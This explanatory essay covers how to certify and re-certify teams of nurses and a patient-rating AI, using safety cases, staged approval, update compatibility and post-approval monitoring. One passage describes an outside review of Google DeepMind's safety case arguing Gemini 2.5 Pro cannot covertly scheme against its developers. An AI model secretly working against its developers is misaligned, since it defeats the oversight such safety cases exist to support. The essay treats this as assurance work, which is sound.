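The author starts with a top claim and keeps dividing it into sub-claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. At each division, she explains why the larger claim should hold if the smaller ones do, and lists her assumptions. Real cases can have hundreds of elements. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on one with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control, and one with 506 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

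A defeater is a doubt that could undermine a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which nurses overlooked most of the AI's errors. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that only nurses who liked the AI took part in the trial. Whoever writes the safety argument has to answer each defeater with more evidence, change the design, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as a remaining risk.

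In every 1,000 patient-nights on the ward, the AI rates 45 worsening patients high and 5 low. The author can divide the permitted misses between these two groups. If nurses miss at most 1% of the 45 and at most 30% of the 5, the team misses at most 0.45 + 1.5 = 1.95 patients, which is just within the limit.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives a high rating to at least 45 of every 50 patients who get worse | Results on old records | New patients resemble the old ones | Nurses may now measure low-rated patients less often |
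| Nurses reach at least 99% of the worsening patients rated high in time | Visit times on the ward (**gap if there are only component tests**) | Nurses respond as quickly after the trial ends | Nurses may silence alerts after many false alarms |
| Nurses catch at least 70% of the worsening patients rated low | Simulator trial with wrong ratings (**gap if there are only component tests**) | Real errors are as easy to spot as those in the trial | Nurses in the trial may have expected errors |
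| Nights on the ward resemble the tested ones | Staffing and patient records | The records show what makes a night difficult | Nobody tested a night with a nurse missing |

If the author has only component test results, she might fill the third row with the nurses' unaided rate of four in five. That rate is above the 70% she needs, but it doesn't show how nurses perform when they can see a rating.

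In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues call this mistake fallacious composition, which means inferring the properties of a system from those of its components without considering how they interact. They found it in a preliminary safety case for European air traffic control. The argument was that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, but it didn't cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region.

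Suppose the hospital runs a trial to fill the gap in the third row. Thirty nurses each see ten worsening patients whom the AI has wrongly rated low, and together they miss 60 of the 300, or 20%. If the within-nurse correlation is again 0.2, these cases provide about as much information as 107 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The true miss rate is therefore probably below 28%, which supports the sub-claim.

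Showing the 99% in the second row takes longer. By the 3/n rule, the hospital needs about 300 worsening patients with high ratings, and the nurses must reach all of them in time. A 30-bed ward has that many such patients in about 220 nights, or just over seven months. Until then the sub-claim lacks support, and the author should leave that cell visibly incomplete.

### Cases written to persuade

People who write assurance cases often work for the organisation seeking approval. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of assurance cases. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she objects that their writers look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached (confirmation bias) and often try to show safety only after the design is finished. Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that research has shown a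 safety case free of this bias to be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway.

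Reviewers don't reliably catch such flaws. Two members of Greenwell's team independently read the nine-page diagrammed argument for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace. One found 15 flaws in the reasoning and the other found 18, but only 4 were the same. They differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring flaw after the first few times. But all 4 shared findings were in that flaw's category, and when the reviewers worked separately, they agreed on none of the 13 flaws they found in other categories.

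This was a small study, and the reviewers examined the reasoning, not whether the airspace was safe. They did better on the air traffic case with the missing handovers, where both noticed the fallacious composition. A certifier should still expect a single reviewer to miss a lot.

A larger team can find more, but the review takes more work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a published safety case for Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers, and that this model didn't have both.

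The reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm". It covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A certifier would have the same difficulty with a case for a nurse-and-AI team that didn't define a miss or name the wards. The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth by citing ordinary accidents in which nobody had hidden anything, such as Knight Capital's in 2012. The trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million.

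It is hard to say whether assurance cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the method's value is poor. The main study of its effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews. *Safety Cases* adds that an assurance case always costs money that could have paid for other safety work.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's stronger claim that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. But offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation, so researchers would have to compare similar rigs under different rules to learn what safety cases contribute.

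### Arguing the opposite

Most of the proposed remedies assign someone to attack the case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for defeaters throughout development and recording the doubts and the answers. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that these reviewers usually arrive near the end. They also propose a counter-case, which is a complete assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The reviewers of the DeepMind case developed three such arguments.

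A counter-case for the ward would claim that the team misses at least 2 patients per 1,000 patient-nights. That would be true if nurses overlooked 2 of the 5 worsening patients whom the AI rates low. To refute the claim, the hospital has to know how often nurses open low-rated charts when they can see the ratings. If it has only component tests, it can't do so, and the certifier can see that those tests don't show whether the safety case or the counter-case is right.

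In interviews with 19 practitioners, Diemert and colleagues found that the most common ways of checking a case were review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, so other engineers may work differently. The practitioners preferred these methods to calculating a numerical level of confidence, and they had some reason to. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these calculations and mostly failed or got implausible results.

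One simple score counts how many of the recorded doubts the author has resolved. But nine out of ten is little comfort if the tenth is that nurses ignore low-rated charts, and an author can raise the score by adding trivial doubts and answering them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poor records of how authors handle doubts make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each doubt, which records

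- who raised it and what expertise they had,
- where it applies and how serious it is,
- why the team accepted or dismissed it, and
- what risk remains and what should reopen the question.

The cards have been tried on two systems but not yet tested with users. On the ward, a later reviewer could at least see from a card who had dismissed the worry about silenced alerts, and why.

AI can also help produce doubts. Viger and colleagues had AI generate 171 defeaters for the cruise-control and CERN cases, and reviewers scored each part of a defeater as absent, generic or specific. AI might well generate the doubt that nurses will stop opening low-rated charts, but finding out whether they do still requires a trial.

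### Approving one task at a time

When some doubts remain, a certifier can approve only the work that the evidence covers. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, recommends a version of this called task-based certification. Testers break a mission into tasks, put the system through realistic scenarios for each, and measure qualities such as accuracy, time and safety. The authority approves only the tasks that the system performs well, then approves more as evidence grows, much as a trainee gains qualifications one by one. The guidebook doesn't cover decision aids, but a hospital could use the same approach for them.

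| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurses make their normal rounds, and the AI's ratings can only add visits | Tests of the AI and a hazard analysis |
| 2 | Nurses on one ward choose their visits from the ratings | A simulator trial with wrong ratings, and seven months of timely visits in stage 1 |
| 3 | Nurses on similar wards do the same | No more than 12 misses in 10,000 patient-nights in stage 2 |

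An approval for stage 2 might set these limits, with invented figures like the rest of the example:

- Users: registered nurses who regularly work on this ward, but not temporary staff.
- Training: 20 practice cases, some with wrong ratings, after which the nurse learns which ratings were wrong.
- Workload: at most 15 patients per nurse. Above that, nurses return to their normal rounds.
- Conditions: adult patients, at night, with this version of the AI. Nurses measure every patient every four hours whatever the rating, and visit patients on beta blockers on a fixed schedule.

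Each limit should follow from the evidence. If no nurse in the trial had more than 15 patients, the hospital doesn't know what happens with 20. The hospital must also be able to check that staff keep to the limits. It can see from the record whether nurses measured everyone every four hours, but it can't check whether they followed an instruction to "remain vigilant". Somebody also has to do the checking, which supervisors at Uber rarely did before the crash in Arizona.

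The comparison with a trainee is imperfect. A nurse who has learned to take blood from adults brings some of that skill to treating children, whereas an AI can do well on one task and badly on a very similar one. The nurses' behaviour also changes between stages. In stage 1 they must read every chart, so the hospital learns how they respond to high ratings but not what they will do with low ones once they have a choice. After seven good months, they may even trust the AI more and check it less in stage 2. Stage 2 therefore needs its own trial, preferably with nurses who have been through stage 1.

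The Department of Defense warns that realistic scenarios take time to develop, that the method may need simulators and experts, and that judging some tasks is partly subjective. Narrow approvals can also create hazards. A nurse with 15 patients has to remember which ones the approval excludes, and may forget at four in the morning.

### What authorities require

Participants in a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, described in ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, complained that developers often treated the human as an afterthought. They recommended evaluating the person and the machine as one system in the setting where they would work. Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has required much of this in operational testing of the AI systems it covers. Testers must evaluate how the AI interacts with the human-machine team and consider whether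 users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the teaming.

Testers must also characterise emergent behaviour, which the manual defines as unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions among simple components within an AI system. The requirement refers to a system that changes as it learns from its inputs. A nurse's habit of skipping low-rated charts doesn't clearly fit the manual's definition, although another passage counts the human as part of the system. A certifier would do better to apply the requirement to the whole team.

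The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or other advanced types of AI. There are plans to add these when test procedures mature. A military version of the ward's AI, trained on old records with known outcomes, would fall under the manual, but a language model that read the same charts and wrote advice wouldn't. In July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, still showed the December 2024 edition without changes in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

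*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a March request from the department for a system that could test any developer's AI and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The request also covers attacks through malicious prompts, which suggests that the department has language models in mind. It invites proposals from companies but doesn't require any programme to run such a comparison.

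Even a compulsory test needs someone to check it. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, summarising the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports that the Trump administration cut the authorised civilian staff of the office that wrote the manual from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes the office oversees from 251 to 152. The office approves exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees, so it now reviews exceptions for fewer programmes.

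Programmes don't always follow advice closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the US Government Accountability Office of ten officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

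Civilian authorities differ in how much evidence on the team they require.

| Authority | What it asks for | Evidence on the team |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Objectives for human-AI teaming, including workload, training and oversight | Advised in its AI guidance |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Flight-deck equipment that trained crews can use safely | Required for the crew's tasks; guidance covers how to show it |
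| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Attention to the performance of the human-AI team | Advised in general; required for some image-reading software |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI that people can oversee effectively | Design for oversight required; no team trial specified |

EASA first published its objectives for teaming as guidance, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. European and American rules for large aircraft already contain a broader requirement that manufacturers show trained crews can safely perform their tasks with the equipment, both by itself and in combination with other equipment. Manufacturers have relied heavily on guidance for their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond to a failure, as Boeing did when it assessed the 737 MAX. The NTSB recommended in 2019 that the FAA develop better methods for validating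 these assumptions and then include those methods in its rules and guidance.

In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One advises developers to focus on how the human-AI team performs, instead of on the model in isolation. The FDA goes further with software that marks and assesses suspicious areas in medical images, requiring the maker to show that people reading the images do better with the software than without it. This binding requirement for evidence on the team wouldn't apply to the ward's AI, which reads records and vital signs.

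Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also names automation bias and requires developers to enable users to remain aware of it. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the emergency department's AI would probably count as high-risk. The ward's AI would probably count too, as medical software that needs an outside assessment.

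As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to listed uses such as triage from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers have to check the latest amended text. Article 14 sets no limit on how many of the AI's errors users may overlook. A developer could give nurses an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether they still miss 60% of the emergencies that the AI rates low.

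## Keeping approval valid when the AI, the people or the work changes

When a hospital approves the ward's nurses and AI, its evidence covers one version of the AI and the nurses who worked there during the trial. A year later, the developer may have replaced the model, and a third of the nurses may have left. Those who stayed have seen thousands more correct ratings and may check new ones less. Staff may also have started using the ratings for something nobody tested, such as deciding which patients can go home.

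An AI update is the easiest of these changes to notice because it comes with a date and a version number. Developers usually justify it by showing that the new version is more accurate, but a more accurate AI can make the team perform worse.

### How a better AI can make a worse team

People who work with an AI for long enough learn where it tends to fail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an update changes where the AI fails. Online workers played a game in which they inspected boxes with an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also work out the answer themselves, for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting would break even on average. To earn anything, players had to learn which boxes Marvin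 got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new version failed only on boxes the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it also failed on boxes the old one had got right. These players did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. Relearning was fairly easy because they saw the result of every round, but a nurse who accepts a wrong low rating may not find out for hours, if at all.

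In an invented example, the nurses in an emergency department know their AI well. In 10,000 cases, the old version makes 200 errors and the nurses catch 80% of them. The new version makes only 100 errors, but 60 are of a kind the nurses haven't seen before.

| Version | Errors | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| New, familiar errors | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| New, unfamiliar errors | 60 | 30% | 42 |
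| New, total | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The updated AI makes half as many errors, but more errors get past the nurses. The update would reduce the number that get past only if the nurses caught at least 47% of the unfamiliar errors. If they eventually caught 80% of these too, only 20 errors would remain, but a nurse who handles 1,000 cases a year would see only six unfamiliar errors among them.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. A simple model that predicts deaths in hospital became more accurate when they retrained it on 5,000 records instead of 200, but it scored only 40%. The emergency department's update would score 99.4%, because it gets wrong only 60 of the 9,800 cases the old version got right. Even a very high score can't show that an update is safe for the team, because safety also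 depends on how many of the new errors the nurses catch.

Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy slightly and a heavy one reduced it more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted this penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average. But if each nurse had her own version of the AI, a certifier would have many more teams to assess.

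### What later research adds

Language models also start to get some questions wrong that they used to answer correctly when developers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. But of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly, the new one got 365 wrong. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that could identify such cases in advance for every task and update.

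Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore asked each question ten times. For the same pair of models, 72% of questions showed no reliable change, many because they were so easy or so hard that scores had little room to move. Among the questions that were neither, 47% improved and 39% got worse. Running each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. A small improvement in the average is not reassuring either, because *MUSCLE* (2024) found more lost answers in updates that brought smaller gains.

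Users don't reliably notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to American Civil War portraits using one of two face-recognition models, which the researchers switched at random. In 49% of cases, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. The screen even showed how many results each search returned, which averaged 378 for the old model and 20 for the new one. The participants were newcomers doing eight searches each, so experienced users might do better.

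Telling people about an update isn't enough if they can't judge whether it's an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a simple game-playing agent and then choose between its old and new versions. When the new version was worse overall, 42.0% of people who saw both versions play the same board again chose the old one, compared with 72.7% of people who saw a board picked to show the difference. A hospital could likewise show its nurses the past records on which two versions of the AI disagree most, including some where the new version is wrong.

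*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a better AI can make a team less accurate. Suppose a nurse notices a patient's fast pulse, and the AI gives him a high rating partly because of the same pulse. If she treats the rating as independent confirmation, she counts the pulse twice, and a stronger AI can give her more evidence to double-count. The effect is small when sample values are put into the paper's formula. If a nurse is right 84.1% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's evidence, improving the AI's accuracy from 59% to 69% lowers the pair's accuracy from 83.7% to 83.1%. The loss disappears once the AI is about as accurate as she is. This result is theoretical, and in the data Kong and colleagues analysed, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points and people gave the AI too little weight.

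### Skill, experience and reliance

A team can change even when its AI isn't updated. If half the nurses in the emergency department leave, and their replacements catch only 30% of the old version's errors that they see, the number left uncaught rises from 40 to 90 out of 200.

People may also lose the ability to work without the AI. Nineteen endoscopists in Poland found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months afterwards. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at necessary tasks as they come to depend on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish study of 1,443 procedures as weak evidence, because comparing two periods can't rule out other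 differences between them.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
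|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The margins of error narrowly rule out a relative fall as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Skill might therefore drop while people use an AI and return after they stop. But nurses on the ward would have been using the AI until it failed, so they would have had no time to regain lost skill. If they lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, they would miss 18 or 19 patients per 1,000 patient-nights without the AI, compared with 10 before the hospital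 introduced it.

Practice can also make people better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two rounds of experiments. AI assistance then no longer improved their results. If a hospital approves an AI because it helps beginners, the AI may no longer help those same people a year later.

### Dynamic certification and retests

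Dynamic certification is a proposal to assess a system repeatedly instead of deciding once. Regulators would approve particular uses in particular contexts and revise those approvals as evidence comes in, much as drug regulators allow limited use before wider use. Unlike task-based certification, it also covers design decisions.

Engineers start with a model of the system, often before they have built anything. They specify its parts, where it should work, what counts as success and which variations it must tolerate. They then try the system in real but closely supervised settings, where testers look for difficult conditions. Once the system is in wider use, they keep monitoring it within the approved limits. Whenever the evidence contradicts the model, they can go back to an earlier stage.

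One example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and might land where a delivery robot is standing. If the drone is as likely to lose its connection as to regain it, the researchers' model predicts that it will complete its mission at least 93% of the time. If test flights showed that the two probabilities differ, the engineers would return to the model and might approve the drone only for places where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%. The drone might already meet this limit in a suburb but need a better radio in a city.

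The requirements are social as well as technical, since a system can work as its designers intended and still not do what its users want. On the ward, the developer might have tuned the AI to avoid false alarms, while the nurses assume that it raises an alarm whenever it is in doubt. Such mismatches often appear only when ordinary users start working with the system, so they need close supervision at that point.

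The drone has no human teammate, which makes its example easier. On the ward, the approval could depend on nurses catching at least 70% of the worsening patients whom the AI rates low. But a drone can log every lost connection, whereas nobody has a complete record of the errors nurses catch. The hospital therefore needs clear events that trigger a retest, such as these invented ones:

| Trigger | What the hospital tests |
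|---|---|
| A new version of the AI, or a change to its data or display | Both versions on the same records, then nurses on cases that only the new version gets wrong |
| A quarter of the trained nurses have left | Newcomers in a simulator, with some wrong ratings |
| A new ward, task or workload | A new hazard analysis, then a trial of that use |
| A serious miss, or a warning from monitoring | The cause, with the ratings switched off if it might recur |
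| Twelve months without a retest | Nurses with and without the AI |

The twelve-month rule is there because reliance and skill can change gradually without any event to draw attention to them.

### Runtime assurance and sudden handovers

Some problems need a response within minutes. Runtime assurance can provide one through a monitor, like the guard Bloomfield and Rushby propose, that switches the system to a safer action when it crosses a limit. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends both runtime assurance and continued testing after acceptance.

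On the ward, the monitor could be a short program that checks whether each patient's measurements are more than four hours old. If they are, the fallback is to remove the patient's rating and add him to the nurse's list of visits. This works well for one patient, because the nurse knows what to do and has time to do it.

Now suppose the record system fails at three in the morning and the monitor removes every rating. A nurse with 15 patients has probably visited the two or so whom the AI rated high. She may not have opened the other 13 charts all night. At five minutes each, she needs more than an hour to catch up, and a patient could get dangerously worse in that time. The fallback is safe only if

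time to notice the problem + time to take over < time until harm.

The Uber test car failed this condition because it alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The ward has more time, but the same failure would affect every ward at once, so a single nurse on call couldn't help them all.

The hospital can leave the last ratings on the screen, marked with the time each was made, and have nurses read every chart at the start of the night so that they are always prepared to take over. It can also run timed rehearsals of AI failures. These give nurses practice working without the AI, but they use some of the time it was supposed to save.

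A monitor that tracks only the AI also can't detect that a nurse has stopped opening low-rated charts. Engineers could add a reminder for any nurse who has opened none by two o'clock, but she might then click through the charts without reading them.

### What to monitor after approval

The hospital can track four signs of how the nurses and the AI work together, though each can mislead.

| Signal | Possible warning | Why it can mislead |
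|---|---|---|
| Overrides become rarer | Nurses check less | The AI may be making fewer errors |
| Nurses agree more often with wrong ratings | They rely on the AI too much | The hospital never learns of some errors |
| Nurses respond faster | They accept ratings without reading charts | They may have become more skilled |
| Staff report fewer near misses | Nobody notices them | There may really be fewer |

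In the emergency department, nurses correctly overrode the old version 160 times in 10,000 cases and the new version 50 times. More errors now get through, but a manager could easily mistake the drop in overrides for proof that the update worked.

The rate at which nurses accept wrong ratings is closest to what the certifier wants to know, but it's the hardest to measure. Timely treatment distorts these records too, because it can make a wrong low rating look right. Suppose that under the new version, nurses accept 50 wrong ratings and catch another 50. If the emergency department later finds all 50 they accepted but only 25 of those they caught, it would conclude that nurses accept 67% of wrong ratings, when the true figure is 50%.

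In three months, a 30-bed ward also has only about 14 worsening patients whom the AI rates low. If nurses catch 70% of them, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, so a serious drop in that rate could easily go unnoticed. A second nurse who examined one randomly chosen low-rated patient every night would find only about two of the AI's misses in a year. Checking patients whose scores are just below the threshold would probably find more, but it wouldn't give a fair estimate of the overall rate.

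Recorded response times and near-miss counts also depend on how managers use them. If managers reward fast responses, nurses have a reason to mark alerts as answered before reaching the patient. If managers blame people who report near misses, people will stop reporting them.

### The case against continual recertification

If the developer released an update every three months, the hospital could not repeat the ward's eleven-month trial for each one. It can reduce the testing by accepting only one update a year and fitting each test to what has changed. About 100 independent cases would be enough to estimate the share of an update's new errors that nurses catch, to within 10 percentage points. Similar wards could share the work. But the hospital would need to keep using the old version in the meantime, which may not be possible if the AI runs on the developer's servers.

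A more serious objection is that regulators may approve a series of small changes that they would have refused as a single change. Suppose the ward's team starts at 1.2 misses per 1,000 patient-nights, and the hospital accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than 10%. After six such updates, the rate could be 2.1 per 1,000, which is over the limit. Nobody would notice the individual increases, because reliably detecting a rise from 1.2 to 1.32 would take more than a million patient-nights with each version.

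Repeated testing also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. A team exactly at the ward's limit has about a 4% chance of passing the eleven-month trial. If a developer submits ten versions that all perform at this level, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three.

The usual response is to compare each version with the original limit instead of the previous version, and to count failed attempts as evidence. This prevents the limit from drifting but does not make small trials more precise. The hospital can also ask people who were not involved in the earlier approvals to review all the changes together.

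Refusing approval also becomes harder over time. By the sixth update, the hospital may have cut its night staff and its nurses may be out of practice, so withdrawing the AI could itself put patients at risk. The hospital can prepare by deciding, before it first approves the AI, what would end that approval, and by keeping enough staff to work without the AI. It should subtract the cost of those staff from the money it expects the AI to save.
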